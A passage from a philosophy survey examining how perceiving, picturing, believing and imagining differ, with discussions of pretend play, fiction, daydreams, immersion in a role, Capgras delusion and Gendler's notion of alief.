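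Images may be poorer only because people form them from memory, which loses detail. This explanation is simpler than his, and to rule it out he would need a case in which memory has kept everything and the image is still poorer. It is hard to see how to find one.

### A border based on format

In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Ned Block distinguishes perception from cognition mainly by format. He argues that perception is by nature iconic, meaning roughly that it represents as pictures do, with parts of the representation standing for parts of the scene. He also argues that it is nonconceptual and nonpropositional, so it does not combine concepts into something like a sentence, as thought can. Part of his evidence is that infants respond to differences between colour categories months before they seem able to use colour concepts in thinking. The difference in format would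 explain why knowing about an illusion does not make it go away, since a sentence-like belief cannot simply replace part of a picture-like representation.

One objection to Block's view that perception is iconic, or picture-like, concerns object files, the records that the visual system seems to keep of individual things as they move. Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs showed people letters inside shapes, removed the letters and moved the shapes. People then named a letter faster if it reappeared in the shape where they had first seen it. In later experiments, the advantage remained when a word was replaced by a picture of the thing it named. Critics of Block conclude that perception keeps some information in a form more like a label than a picture. Block can answer that these records belong to working memory, which he classes as cognition, but he then needs a way to distinguish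 perception from cognition that does not assume that everything perceptual is iconic.

Even if there is a border between seeing a cup and thinking about one, it does not separate seeing from picturing, because mental images are iconic too. Block allows for this by claiming only that perception must be iconic, which leaves open whether some thought is too.

### Seeing a cup and picturing one

Several findings support the idea that perception and imagery share a format. *The Argument from Imagination* describes an experiment on another illusion, in which a vertical line looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length. People who only visualised the lines made the same mistake to the same degree. In a different experiment, people saw one picture with the left eye and another with the right, which normally makes them see the two alternately. If they had visualised one of the pictures beforehand,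 they were more likely to see that one, much as if they had been shown a weak version of it. Mental images also have to be specific in some of the ways that sights do. A person can think about a triangle without thinking of it as pointing in any direction, but a triangle she sees or visualises has to point somewhere.

The same article calls imagery "presentation without presence". It proposes that seeing and picturing share a sensory vehicle, in which felt redness works like the word "red" in a sentence. It claims this theory can explain both what seeing and picturing have in common and why real and hallucinated things both seem present. People may also tell seeing from picturing partly by the strength of the experience, since Cheves Perky found in 1910 that people could mistake faint projected pictures for their own mental images.

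Berardi (2025), in *Varieties of imagery and perception*, measured how well 32 people aged 18 to 25 did the same kinds of task by looking and by imagining. Participants answered yes or no to each question. In one task, they learned the shapes of some capital letters and then decided whether a cross fell on a letter, either with the letter in view or with only a frame on the screen. In others, they judged which of two things was taller, or whether the first and last letters of a word were the same height.

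| Task | Errors, looking | Errors, imagining | Time, looking | Time, imagining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross on a letter | 2.1% | 4.9% | 684 ms | 1,230 ms |
| Heights of letters in a word | 4.3% | 6.3% | 941 ms | 1,758 ms |
| Taller of two things | 4.7% | 24.2% | 1,028 ms | 2,322 ms |
| Colours of things | 9.2% | 25.8% | 2,191 ms | 2,572 ms |
| Arrow pointing at a nearby square | 1.6% | 5.1% | 767 ms | 690 ms |

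People were usually slower and made more errors when imagining than when looking. The arrow task is an exception on speed, perhaps because the arrow flashed for only a twentieth of a second in the imagining version, so people had nothing left to inspect. The large error rates for height and colour partly reflect what people remember about animals and objects, not only the quality of their images. Berardi also reports much slower answers for imagined rotation, but the shapes were upright in the looking version and turned in the imagining version, so the comparison is not fair.

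The letter task shows most clearly how perception and imagery differ. When people could see the letter, they placed the cross almost as quickly for complex letters (692 milliseconds) as for simple ones (676). When they had to imagine the letter, they took 1,377 milliseconds for complex letters and 1,082 for simple ones. This suggests that people build up an image part by part, whereas they can inspect a visible letter whole. Across the battery, though, the tasks fell into the same two groups in both conditions, one for the properties of objects and the other for where things are. This would be expected if imagery draws on the same systems as sight, although 32 people is a small sample for sorting 14 tasks.

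In *The Imaginary* (1940), Jean-Paul Sartre argued that the decisive difference between perception and mental imagery is what people can learn from them. He held that a person can walk round a real object and keep finding out more about it, while an image contains only what the person has put there. For example, someone who claims to have a clear image of the Panthéon in Paris typically cannot count its columns.

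People do sometimes get answers from images, however. Someone who has never thought about the shape of a German shepherd's ears may find out by picturing the dog. Chudnoff repeats Michael Martin's example of Archie, who searches a drawer for a cuff link without noticing it, then recalls on the way to dinner how the drawer looked and realises that the cuff link was in it. Sartre could say that both people already had the information in memory. That seems right, and it narrows his point. An image can help Archie notice what he has already taken in, but he can't learn from it that somebody has since moved the cuff link. If he looks in the drawer again, he will see that it has gone. Perception may involve much prediction, but the incoming signal keeps correcting it, much as each measurement corrects the forecast of a Kalman filter, a method engineers use for tracking.

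This is also why the will affects perception and mental imagery so differently. The woman can decide to look at the cup, squint at it or turn away, but once she is looking, she cannot decide to see a jug. She can picture a jug whenever she likes, and then replace it with a teapot.

It is hard to say whether her image has accuracy conditions, because it is not judged against the table in front of her. An image of a falling cup seems to have them, since it matches some scenes and not others. But Christopher Peacocke pointed out that a person could use the same image to imagine a suitcase or a suitcase with a cat hidden behind it, so the image alone does not determine what she is imagining. Barner (2018), in *On the Nature and Normativity of Imagination*, argues that imagination, unlike belief and perception, has no standard of its own. Its standards come from what someone is using it for, as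 a scientific model's do. Picturing the chip on the wrong side of the cup is a mistake if the woman is trying to remember where the chip is, but not if she is daydreaming.

A mental state can have accurate content without itself being accurate. Quilty-Dunn cites Susanna Siegel's observation that the world may or may not match the content of a desire, but the desire itself is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Imagery in a daydream is similar. But a visual experience of a falling cup would itself be inaccurate if the cup were standing still, because the experience presents the fall as happening.

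The table below compares the three states in their usual forms. The last column covers only idle picturing, because an image can also be part of a belief.

| | Perceiving | Believing | Picturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the stimulus | Yes, for as long as the stimulus is there | Indirectly, as evidence, and the belief can outlast the stimulus | No |
| Can be overruled | Yes, by belief, but the appearance usually stays | Yes, by evidence, and the belief normally goes | There is no claim to overrule |
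| Subject to the will | Only in where and how one looks | Not directly | Usually, though some images intrude |
| Presents its content as actual | Yes, as present to the senses | Yes, as true | No |

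## Imagining: a separate attitude, or belief about what is pretended or possible

At Alan Leslie's pretend tea party, the experimenter turned one of two toy cups upside down, put it back and asked each child to point to the full cup and the empty cup. Both cups were empty, but all ten two-year-olds picked the overturned cup as empty and the other as full, Langland-Hassan reports in *Pretense, Imagination, and Belief*.

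The child believes that the upright cup is empty but imagines that it is full. She both believes and imagines that the overturned cup is empty. So a person can imagine something whether or not she believes it, and false content is not what makes a state an imagining.

An explanation of the game has to cover the quarantine that keeps the child from expecting a wet table. It also has to cover mirroring, Gendler's (2003) term in *On the relation between pretense and belief* for the way events in the game mostly unfold as real ones would. And it can credit the child only with abilities that a two-year-old has, whereas children do not reliably pass false-belief tests until they are between four and five. In these tests, someone puts an object in a container and leaves, a second person moves it, and the child has to say where the first person will look.

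### A separate store

In *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, Nichols and Stich hold that the mind keeps pretend contents in a separate workspace, the possible world box. A child's pretend tea party begins when the content "we are going to have a tea party" enters this box. The child doesn't believe it, but she starts from it to build up a description of what the world would be like if it were true.

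She can do this because the contents of the box are in the same code as her beliefs, so the mechanisms that draw conclusions from beliefs can also work on pretend contents and combine them with what she knows about cups and liquids. Nichols and Stich also think that the box shares an updating mechanism with belief. When the woman learns that her son has put the cup away, she stops believing that it is on the table and keeps the thousands of beliefs that the news does not affect. Similarly, when the experimenter tips the cup, the child's updater removes "this cup is full" from the box and leaves the contents about the other cup unchanged.

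Inference and updating produce only what follows from the premise, but people who pretend add much more. Nichols and Stich asked ten college students to act out scenes such as a meal in a fancy restaurant. In one scene, a diner asked for a sharper knife, and the waiter came back with an imaginary two-handed Japanese sword and accidentally beheaded the diner's companion. Because nothing about restaurants implies this, Nichols and Stich add a script elaborator to their account, a mechanism that fills in details the premise leaves open.

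The last step in the account explains how the box leads to behaviour. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone comes to believe that if it were a telephone, she would hold one end to her ear and talk into the other. She also wants to behave as she would if it were one, and the belief and the desire together make her do so. Nichols and Stich insist that this desire is real, and that the child does not need a pretend desire to ring her grandmother.

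On this theory, a child can imagine that the cup is full while believing that it is empty without contradiction, just as she can want it to be full while believing that it is empty. She would contradict herself only if she believed both things about the actual cup. The two contents stay separate because the possible world box has no direct connection to the systems that control action. What she imagines can affect what she does only by giving her beliefs about what would happen if the pretence were true, and those beliefs are compatible with everything she knows about the real cups.

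### Recreating belief and perception

Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft start from people's ability to take up perspectives other than their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that imagination is a capacity to recreate other mental states. On this view, someone who visualises the Statue of Liberty simulates the experience of seeing it, and someone who imagines that she is in New York simulates the belief that she is there. Philosophers call this view recreativism, and Arcangeli defends a current version of it in *Imagination Between Bats and Cats*.

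Recreativists think the child at the tea party is in a state that works like the belief that the cup is full. She draws the conclusions a believer would draw, which explains mirroring. Currie and Ravenscroft also think that people can recreate desires. In an example from David Velleman, a child imagines that she is an elephant and "drinks" from a chair with her arm. Velleman's explanation is that a wish to drink combines with what she imagines, much as an ordinary desire combines with a belief. Nichols and Stich would explain it by her real desire to behave as an elephant would.

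But if imagining produces conclusions and actions in the same way as belief, a recreativist needs to explain why it isn't belief. Van Leeuwen (2011), in *Imagination Is Where the Action Is*, says that nobody who holds this kind of view has given a satisfactory answer. One possible answer is that recreated beliefs have different causes from ordinary beliefs. If the child believed the cup was full, she would stop believing it when she looked inside, but looking inside doesn't stop her imagining it.

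Van Leeuwen also raises a problem about recreated desires. He finds Limburger cheese disgusting even to imagine, but he can pretend to eat a plateful. A recreativist has to explain his behaviour by an imaginary desire to eat the cheese, and his disgust by an imaginary desire not to eat it. This is not absurd, because people have conflicting desires about real food too. But the recreativist still has to say why the first desire produces the action and the second produces the feeling, rather than the reverse.

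### A label in the content

Leslie himself explained pretence differently. He asked how a child can think of a banana as a telephone without damaging what she knows about bananas and telephones. If she simply stored the thought that this yellow fruit is a telephone, she might expect other telephones to be edible. He proposed that the mind copies the thought "it is a telephone" and decouples the copy from its usual connections, much as quotation marks let a journalist report that a minister said "taxes will fall" without claiming that they will.

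The decoupled copy, "it is a telephone", then becomes part of a longer thought, such as that Mother is pretending this banana is a telephone. The child believes the longer thought but not the copy within it. On this view she already has a concept of pretending, and so an early understanding of other minds. Friedman and Leslie (2007) point out that Leslie and his colleagues used this model to predict that autistic children would have trouble understanding other minds. They also cite a brain-imaging study in which adults watching pretend scenes used regions associated with such understanding.

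Other evidence suggests that young children understand pretending more simply than adults do. In a 1993 study by Angeline Lillard, four-year-olds met a toy troll called Moe, who hopped up and down but had never heard of kangaroos. Most of them said that Moe was pretending to be a kangaroo. They may have thought that pretending to be something is just acting like it. If so, two-year-olds probably do not use an adult concept of pretending when they play.

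In 2000 Leda Cosmides and John Tooby extended the idea of decoupling to any information that holds only within limits. They proposed that the mind gives such information a scope label, such as "in the story", "according to my brother" or "last winter". The mind can combine unlabelled information with anything else a person knows, but it mostly combines labelled information within its label. Conclusions drawn from labelled information carry the same label. A child who hears a story in which wolves can talk and a wolf is at the door concludes that, in the story, someone at the door can talk, but concludes nothing about the wolves at the zoo. On this account, "in the game, this cup is full" doesn't contradict "this cup is empty", just as "it is raining in Leeds" doesn't contradict "it is dry in Cairo".

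### Langland-Hassan's reduction

Langland-Hassan goes further than Leslie or Cosmides and Tooby, since he thinks that imaginings are made of ordinary beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states. Langland-Hassan (2021), *Book Symposium*, borrows the philosopher Fred Dretske's slogan that if you can't make a thing, you don't know how it works. A recipe for a cake can't include a cake as an ingredient. He thinks most theories of imagination make this mistake, because they explain imagining with a belief-like or perception-like state that is itself an imagining.

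Langland-Hassan accepts that imagining something is not the same as believing it, but says that an imagining can still consist of a belief with a different content. Similarly, suspecting that the butler did it isn't believing that he did it, but it may just be believing that he quite likely did. Imaginings also don't all have to consist of the same kind of state. Someone who imagines that Bernie Sanders is president may be judging that he is president in a novel, judging that he could have been president, or wanting him to be president.

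His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Attitude imagining is rich, elaborated thought about what is unreal, fictional or possible, and it does not tend to leave the thinker with mistaken beliefs.
2. The good reasons to think that people imagine come from what imagining helps them do, such as pretend, reason about hypothetical cases, enjoy fiction and create things.
3. Beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states can explain each of these activities, as long as their contents need not match the content of the imagining.
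4. Everyone already accepts that people have these states.
5. There is no good reason to add a further kind of state if the states that everyone accepts can do the same work.
6. So there is no good reason to think that imagining is a further kind of state.

At the tea party, the child judges that if the cups had held tea, the overturned one would now be empty and the other would still be full. She wants to play along, so she points accordingly. Langland-Hassan argued in his earlier paper that this explanation is a problem for Nichols and Stich, because they also credit the child with beliefs about what would happen if the pretence were true. If these beliefs are enough to produce the pretending, their theory doesn't need the possible world box to explain it. Nichols and Stich could reply that the child needs the box to arrive at these beliefs. Langland-Hassan thinks she can infer them from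 her existing beliefs about what generally happens when people tip cups over.

Nichols and Stich think the child represents the cup as full without being committed to anything, whereas Langland-Hassan thinks she is committed to something true, namely that the cup would be full if the game were real. She doesn't falsely believe that the cup is full, because its being full is only part of what she believes. His theory also explains why people can imagine absurd things at will. They can't choose to believe that a lump of mud is a pie, but they can choose to think about a game in which it is one. Since they never believe that the mud is food, they don't eat it.

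### Reading that a character dies

A woman reads in a novel that the captain has drowned. On the separate-attitude view, she imagines that he has drowned and concludes that his daughter is now an orphan. She also believes that he drowns in the novel, and will say so if a friend asks about the plot. Langland-Hassan thinks that in her case the imagining and this belief are the same.

Someone who has read a novel can answer a quiz question about it ten years later without imagining anything. Langland-Hassan can explain this without treating imagining and believing as two separate states, because he counts only rich, elaborated thought as imagining. On his account, she actively judges what happens in the novel as she reads, scene by scene and often with images, while at the quiz she merely recalls a fact.

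Her sadness is harder to explain. Gilmore, in *Commentary by Jonathan Gilmore on Explaining Imagination*, asks how beliefs and desires about a fiction could explain pity for Lily Bart, the heroine of Edith Wharton's *The House of Mirth*. They could explain a reader's disappointment with a novel in which Lily doesn't triumph. But the reader pities Lily, not the novel. Langland-Hassan can reply that the reader's belief is also about Lily, since it is about what happens to her in the story.

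Chasid (2025), in *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining*, sharpens the problem by considering people who return to a story whose ending they know. In David Fincher's film *The Game*, the hero appears to shoot his brother dead and then tries to kill himself, but the brother turns out to be unhurt. People who have seen the film before can still feel dismay at the shooting. They imagine the brother is dead, although they know that in the film he is alive. So what they imagine differs from what they believe about the story.

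Suppose the captain turns up alive in chapter twenty, and the woman rereads the novel. Langland-Hassan could say that when she reaches chapter nine, she believes that the novel presents the captain as drowned at that point. Chasid objects that this belief would not upset her unless she wanted the novel not to present him as drowned in chapter nine. If she wanted that, a new edition without the scene should satisfy her, but in fact his return in chapter twenty is what relieves her.

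Chasid made a similar objection in 2021, in *Commentary by Alon Chasid on Explaining Imagination (with reply)*. Langland-Hassan answered that whatever solves the general puzzle of why people care about events they know to be fictional should also explain why they care about events that the story will later reverse. He suggested that people respond by default to how a story presents things at the time, although knowing the ending can interfere. For example, someone who has seen *The Shining* may not warm to Jack Nicholson's character at the start. He added that people often imagine fictional events without being moved, so calling the state an imagining doesn't explain the emotion.

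He is right about that, and both sides need to explain why some stories move people. But the woman's sadness on the second reading is easier to explain on the separate-attitude view. She imagines that the captain is dead and wants him to be alive, and that sort of combination makes people sad. If she only believes that chapter nine presents him as dead, and knows that he isn't, she has nothing to be sad about.

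### Daydreams

Chasid also argues from imaginings that simply come to mind. Someone who has just found a pair of dice in a drawer may imagine for a moment that they are chatting with each other. This imagining lacks four features that beliefs usually have:

- It is not correct or incorrect.
- It does not rest on reasons or evidence, good or bad.
- It does not clash with her other beliefs in a way that makes her reconsider them.
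- She can easily report what she imagined, but she can't report any judgment that she made.

Langland-Hassan would have to identify the imagining with a belief that has these features. As no game or novel is involved, the obvious candidate is the belief that dice could chat. But if someone asks her, she will probably say that they couldn't. Experiments show that even children judge some things they can imagine, such as flying pigs, to be impossible. She might believe that chatting dice are logically possible, meaning that the idea contains no contradiction, but she was probably not thinking about logic. The imagining isn't a desire either, because she need not want the dice to chat. Daydreams can also affect how people feel. Someone who imagines that gazing at three new moons in a row prevents cancer may feel cheerful, but the thought that this is merely possible would hardly cheer anyone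 up.

In his 2021 reply to Chasid, Langland-Hassan says that people do much of their reasoning unconsciously, so a judgment can seem to come from nowhere. He also thinks that most daydreams come from a person's worries, plans and desires, and that once we know these, we can usually easily see the daydream as wanting, planning or working out what might happen. This account of daydreams is plausible for a shoe salesman who daydreams about being rich and famous, but it does not help with Chasid's example from the same exchange, in which he suddenly imagines that the cheesecake he has just baked will taste like a burger.

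Langland-Hassan admits that it is hard to say what ordinary state this could be. He answers that the only evidence for such an imagining is introspection, and he does not trust introspection to reveal what kind of state a person is in, especially when the state does not affect anything they perceive, infer or do. He thinks theories of imagination should start from what we can observe people doing.

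This policy is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the example. A person can tell someone about the burger-flavoured cheesecake and laugh about it, so the episode has observable effects. Chasid adds that people can normally say what they have judged just by saying how things are, without examining their own minds, but the daydreamer can't. He needs only one kind of imagining that Langland-Hassan can't reduce, and odd daydreams look like such a kind. But Chasid allows that particular activities, including pretending, may not need a separate attitude. The tea party might then involve only beliefs and desires, even if the child has an irreducible imagining when she pictures her shoes arguing that afternoon.

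### Playing the part of a believer

If imagining is a separate attitude, we should be able to say what it is. Chasid's *A normative aspect of imagining* starts with daydreams that seem to go wrong. Diane daydreams that a penguin approaches her on an Arctic expedition, and she is embarrassed when she learns that there are no penguins in the Arctic. Someone who already knew this could have the same daydream and have nothing to be embarrassed about. Since neither of them set out to imagine the Arctic accurately, Chasid concludes that imagining must have its own standard, which only Diane failed to meet.

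Kendall Walton proposed that imagining aims at what is true in the fiction, as belief aims at what is true. Chasid objects that readers who fall for a false lead planted by the author would then be making a mistake, even though they are reading properly. He proposes instead that to imagine is to play the part of a believer in the imaginary world. Someone playing this part should imagine whatever that world presents as true at the time, even if she knows the story will later show it to be false. Sometimes other imaginings present a thing as true, as when a daydream includes penguin tracks in the snow. In other cases the daydream relies on the facts, as Diane's did with penguins, and then a false belief can spoil it.

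But a simpler explanation for her embarrassment is that her daydream revealed her belief that penguins live in the Arctic. The other daydreamer had no such belief. Chasid accepts this kind of explanation for people who set out to imagine something real and get it wrong, and it is not clear why it should fail when the daydream is spontaneous.

His account does better with the second reading of the novel. In chapter nine, the woman is playing the part of someone who believes what the chapter relates, so she imagines that the captain is dead. But Chasid (2025), in *Belief-like Imagination*, defines imagining by pretending or role-playing, whereas most philosophers explain pretending by imagining. He therefore has to treat pretending as basic, and as something that people can do without intending to. Langland-Hassan would say that this still explains imagining by something that already includes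 it.

### From imagining to action

Van Leeuwen thinks Nichols and Stich are wrong about how pretence produces action. He once saw two comedians, while acting out a duel, pretend to mount pterodactyls and joust. Nichols and Stich's theory implies that each comedian believed he would mount a pterodactyl if he were in a duel, which nobody believes. Similarly, someone pretending to be a doctor can choose whether to pretend to operate or pretend to refuse, but she doesn't choose what to believe she would do as a doctor.

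Nichols and Stich can partly reply that the beliefs can concern what *might* happen if the premise were true. The pretend doctor can believe that she might operate and also that she might refuse, and then do whichever she prefers. This helps less with the pterodactyls, which most people's beliefs about duels would not include even as a possibility. The comedians could add the pterodactyls to the premise, but they would be doing so in imagination, before they had any belief about them. Langland-Hassan's earlier theory has the same difficulty, since it explains imagining by judgments about what would *probably* happen. He can now say that the comedians decided that the duel would have pterodactyls in it, much as he says that readers decide on details an author has left out.

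Van Leeuwen's other objection concerns pretense within pretense. In *Rebel Without a Cause*, James Dean plays a teenager who pretends to be a married man looking for a house. Nichols and Stich would need Dean to have a belief about what he would do if he were a teenager and, within that supposition, a married man. Van Leeuwen finds this incoherent. Recreativists would need one set of imaginary beliefs and desires to cover both the teenager and the married man.

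On his account, imagining can guide action directly, and beliefs influence what people imagine rather than connecting the imagining to the action. The imaginings closest to action are images and plans of movement, which people fit into the scene they perceive. He describes jogging down a street and seeing a skunk. He visualised it spraying, pictured a route across the road that would avoid the spray, and ran along it. The skunk was real and the spray was imaginary, but both had a position in the same street, and he needed both to work out how far to run. He could have pretended to avoid an imaginary skunk in almost the same way.

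The child at the tea party may similarly picture tea inside the cup she sees. If so, her imagery does not keep the imagined tea and the real cup in separate stores. Van Leeuwen places the separation at a higher level, in beliefs and other attitudes about the scene. The jogger facing a real skunk believes that *that* is a skunk and expects it to be solid if he runs into it, while the jogger who is pretending believes that *that* is an imaginary skunk. In Dean's case, such attitudes keep track of which story each action belongs to. They work much like scope labels, but apply to an image.

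Van Leeuwen also uses his account to explain behaviour that is only partly pretence. Two friends at a swimming pool hold up ten fingers after a good dive, as competition judges do. They are doing more than giving their opinion, but they are not quite pretending to be judges. He suggests that an image of a judge influenced how they moved, although they did not intend to pretend. A theory on which every action is driven by either belief or imagination has trouble explaining this. He acknowledges that, as far as he knew, nobody had rigorously tested whether people who pretend combine images with what they see in this way.

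### A process instead of a state

Nicholas Wiltsher thinks that imagination is a process, whereas the store and label accounts both treat an imagining as a state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he objects that theories of imaginative states leave out creative imagining, a gap that Currie and Ravenscroft concede in their own theory. He distinguishes mental processes by their rules for moving from one state to the next. Reasoning about the facts should move from evidence to what it supports. Imagining can start from the same beliefs and desires but changes them as a lens changes a view, magnifying some, sharpening others and distorting others.

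This fits the novelist who starts from her feelings about her brother and ends up with a jealous king, and the waiter who turned a request for a sharper knife into a beheading. It fits the tea party less well. The child moves from "the cup was full and he tipped it" to "the cup is empty" exactly as she would if the tea were real, so the rule for this step doesn't show whether she is imagining. A theory of the process alone also doesn't explain quarantine, since the process leaves the child with the thought that one cup is full, and something has to keep her from believing it. Wiltsher could add that the process is not allowed to end in a belief about the actual cup. But the mind would then need something like a store or a label to keep track of which thoughts came from imagining.

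### Telling the theories apart

Whether a store and a label differ depends on what the label does. A library could keep its novels in a separate room, or shelve them among the histories with green stickers. If the librarians treat the novels the same way in both cases, readers will get the same service. Nichols and Stich's box is shorthand for how the mind treats certain contents. If a scope label only makes the mind treat a content in that way, the two theories describe the same functional role.

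A separate store for imaginings and a system of labels could still differ in how they break down. Damage to the store could affect all imaginings at once, whereas labels would tend to be lost one at a time. So if an injury left someone unable to imagine anything, while her beliefs and her reasoning about them were normal, this would be some evidence for a separate store. People who remember a claim but forget that it came from a story seem to fit the label view better. But neither kind of evidence is decisive, because an injury could destroy the ability to read labels, and a single imagining could end up outside its store.

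Langland-Hassan's proposal differs from both. In the library, it is like replacing a novel in which the captain drowns with a factual guide to the novel, which reports that he drowns in it. The guide can contain mistakes in a way that the novel can't. Langland-Hassan accepts that dissociations, where people lose one ability and keep another, might support a separate attitude. The relevant patient could say what would happen if a cup of tea tipped over, and would want to join in the game, but couldn't pretend. Autism is not a clear case, because autistic children tend to have difficulty both with pretending and with understanding false beliefs, and Nichols and Stich note that rival theories all claim to explain this.

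Evidence about child development can also test these theories. If children can pretend before they can think about what would happen if things were different, their pretending can't consist of beliefs about that. Leslie's theory is more vulnerable to such evidence because it requires a two-year-old to have a concept of pretending, whereas a label that only controls how her mind treats a thought need not involve any concept she understands.

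Ordinary adults can also provide evidence, because beliefs about games, stories and possibilities are still beliefs, so they can be wrong and evidence can change them. A reader who wrongly thinks that the captain drowned in chapter ten will change her mind when she checks the novel. If the momentary thought of two dice chatting is also a belief, it should be possible for that thought to be mistaken, and some evidence should make the person give it up.

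## States that seem to lie between imagining and believing

A child at a pretend tea party imagines that the cups are full and believes that they are empty. It is less clear whether a child is imagining or believing when she is so absorbed in a game that she has stopped thinking of it as one. Philosophers have used cases like hers, along with delusions, irrational fears and religious convictions, to argue that some states are neither plainly imaginings nor plainly beliefs.

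### Losing oneself in a part

In *Man on the Moon*, Jim Carrey played the comedian Andy Kaufman. A colleague, Bob Zmuda, said that Carrey was himself on only two of the 85 days of filming and was Kaufman or one of Kaufman's characters the rest of the time. *Belief and Desire in Imagination and Immersion* (Schellenberg, 2013) calls this kind of absorption imaginative immersion. An immersed person does not consciously think about the fact that she is imagining. Children reach this state easily, and good actors can move in and out of it.

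Schellenberg thinks that immersion partly breaks down the quarantine around what people imagine. Someone immersed in imagining that she is a talented wizard may start to take this to be true. Her state then has some of the functional role of imagining and some of the role of belief. Because people can slip into immersion without noticing any jump, Schellenberg concludes that imagining and believing lie on a continuum, as yellow and red do, with clear cases at both ends and cases in the middle that are hard to classify.

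In *The Imagination Box*, Liao and Doggett (2014) reply with the example of a mother whose daughter drags her into a game of cops and robbers. She plays the police officer half-heartedly at first, but gradually becomes absorbed in the game. They say she starts by believing that she is a mother pretending to be a police officer, and ends by imagining that she is a police officer. Both the content and the attitude have changed, so a continuum of attitudes cannot explain the whole transition. They also say that she never believes she is a police officer. Sinhababu adds that she is unlikely to notice that the police have not paid her and call them about it.

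Schellenberg could answer the point about content by saying that the mother faintly imagines being a police officer from the start, and that this one state becomes more like a belief as she gets absorbed. The mother's lack of interest in her pay is harder to answer, and real children provide similar evidence. Claire Golomb and Regina Kuersten had an adult play with three- and four-year-olds and then act as if she had lost track of reality. During a pretend picnic, she bit into a cookie made of Playdough. The children were shocked, and one asked, "Yuck, do you always eat Playdough?" If they had partly believed that it was a cookie, it is unclear why eating it shocked them. Similarly, Carrey kept track of where the cameras were, although Kaufman, whom he was playing, was not making a film.

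Schellenberg accepts that immersed people keep their ordinary beliefs in the background. A girl who uses her arms as a crocodile's jaws still believes that they are arms, even if she is not thinking about it. So the children's surprise does not refute the continuum outright, but it leaves very little for the supposed partial belief to explain. Liao and Doggett also point out that the mother can probably say easily afterwards that she was only imagining, whereas a shade between yellow and red does not get easier to classify once someone has stopped looking at it.

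We still need to explain why immersed people act without stopping to think that they are playing. *Immersion is Attention / Becoming Immersed* (Liao 2017) explains this by where their attention is. On this view, the mother is attending to the escaping robber instead of the rules of the game, and her attitudes are the usual ones. A smooth change from imagining to believing is not good evidence for a continuum either. Sinhababu observes that people pass smoothly from seeing food on their plates to believing that it is there, although seeing and believing are different states.

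### The missing wife

A 59-year-old man, called Fred in the case report, came home one day and asked his wife, Wilma, where Wilma was. She said she was right there. Fred firmly denied it and said Wilma had probably gone out and would come back later. He had Capgras delusion, in which people claim that a near-identical impostor has replaced someone they know, usually someone close to them.

According to *Delusions as Doxastic States* (Bayne 2011), doubts about whether delusions are beliefs go back at least to the psychiatrist Eugen Bleuler in the early twentieth century. One of the main arguments is that delusions do not have the functional role of beliefs. Some patients, for example, say that a replica has taken their wife's place, but show little concern about living with the replica or about what has happened to the real wife. Someone who believed this would surely look for her. Fred's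 case is different, because he had no reason to search for Wilma if he expected her back.

Gregory Currie proposes that the patient imagines that his wife is gone and mistakes this imagining for a belief. People normally recognise their imaginings partly because they are aware of producing them, so a patient who has lost that awareness could make this mistake. This would explain why he does not search for her, since imaginings normally have little effect on what people do outside a game or story. In The Brains Blog's *Imagination and delusion*, Neil Levy objects that people who think they believe something generally do believe it as a result. Currie therefore has to explain why the patient's state still lacks the effects of a belief after the patient has taken it for one.

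Currie's view also has trouble with patients who attack the supposed impostor. Philip Gerrans, who defends a related view, replied to Levy that people often act on what they imagine. A parent whose teenager is late home may phone friends and drive around the suburb without believing that the child is in hospital. But she probably thinks an accident is possible, and even a small credence in something so terrible would give her reason to phone. Her behaviour is therefore not good evidence that imagining alone can motivate action as belief does.

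Andy Egan proposed in 2008 that a delusion is a state between imagining and believing. Like a belief, it leads patients to make sincere assertions and sometimes to attack people. Like an imagining, it does not rest on ordinary evidence, persists when the evidence is against it, and affects less of what the patient thinks and does than a belief would. Egan does not expect such states to be common, because they would serve people badly.

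A third view is that the delusion is a belief caused by an abnormal experience. When people see a familiar face, they normally recognise whose it is and also feel that it is familiar. This feeling goes with a slight increase in the skin's electrical conductance, a sign of emotional arousal. People with prosopagnosia cannot say whose face they are looking at, but their skin still responds more strongly to familiar faces. In one experiment on the condition, accuracy in recognising which of two faces had appeared before was only 53%, barely better than chance, but the face seen before was preferred 70% of the time.

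Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young suggested in 1990 that Capgras delusion is the reverse, with the patient recognising his wife's features but not getting the feeling that normally comes with them. In *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion* (1997), Ellis, Young and colleagues tested the prediction that such patients would respond only weakly to familiar faces. They compared five people who had the delusion with five middle-aged members of the public and five other psychiatric patients. As Ellis and Young had predicted, the people with the delusion did not show the usual stronger skin response to familiar faces, though the groups were small.

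The missing response cannot be the whole explanation, because a man who felt nothing when he saw his wife might conclude that he was ill. *What is Capgras delusion?* (2022) proposes that the weak response prompts the idea of an impostor, but the idea becomes a belief only if the patient's ability to evaluate hypotheses is also impaired. This would help explain why the patient keeps the belief when everyone tells him it is false.

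Sinhababu thinks this kind of explanation makes Egan's intermediate state unnecessary. He says that if he woke up and his body kept looking blue, he would probably come to believe that it was blue without changing many of his other beliefs. He might try to wash the colour off, but would otherwise carry on much as before. A strange experience can therefore produce a belief with narrow effects. But a missing wife matters more than blue skin, and a husband who believes that his wife is missing has obvious reasons to act.

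The skin-conductance evidence does not settle this dispute, because it concerns where the idea comes from, not whether the patient believes it, imagines it or is in a state between the two. Currie could say that the missing feeling prompts an imagining, and Egan that it prompts an intermediate state. The patients' sincere assertions and occasional violence favour the belief view, while their lack of worry counts against it. Someone who holds the belief view can say that the illness also prevents the belief from having some of its usual effects, but should then explain how.

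### On the glass walkway

The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the canyon's rim, about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. When it opened in 2007, a reporter saw a visitor who gripped the side with one hand and a security guard's arm with the other, afraid to move towards the transparent middle. In *Alief and Belief* (2008), Gendler says visitors who step onto the glass must believe it will hold, or they would stay off it. But they also have what she calls an alief, whose content is roughly "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" An alief combines a representation (here, of the drop), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to act (by retreating). Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts triggers all three together, whatever she believes.

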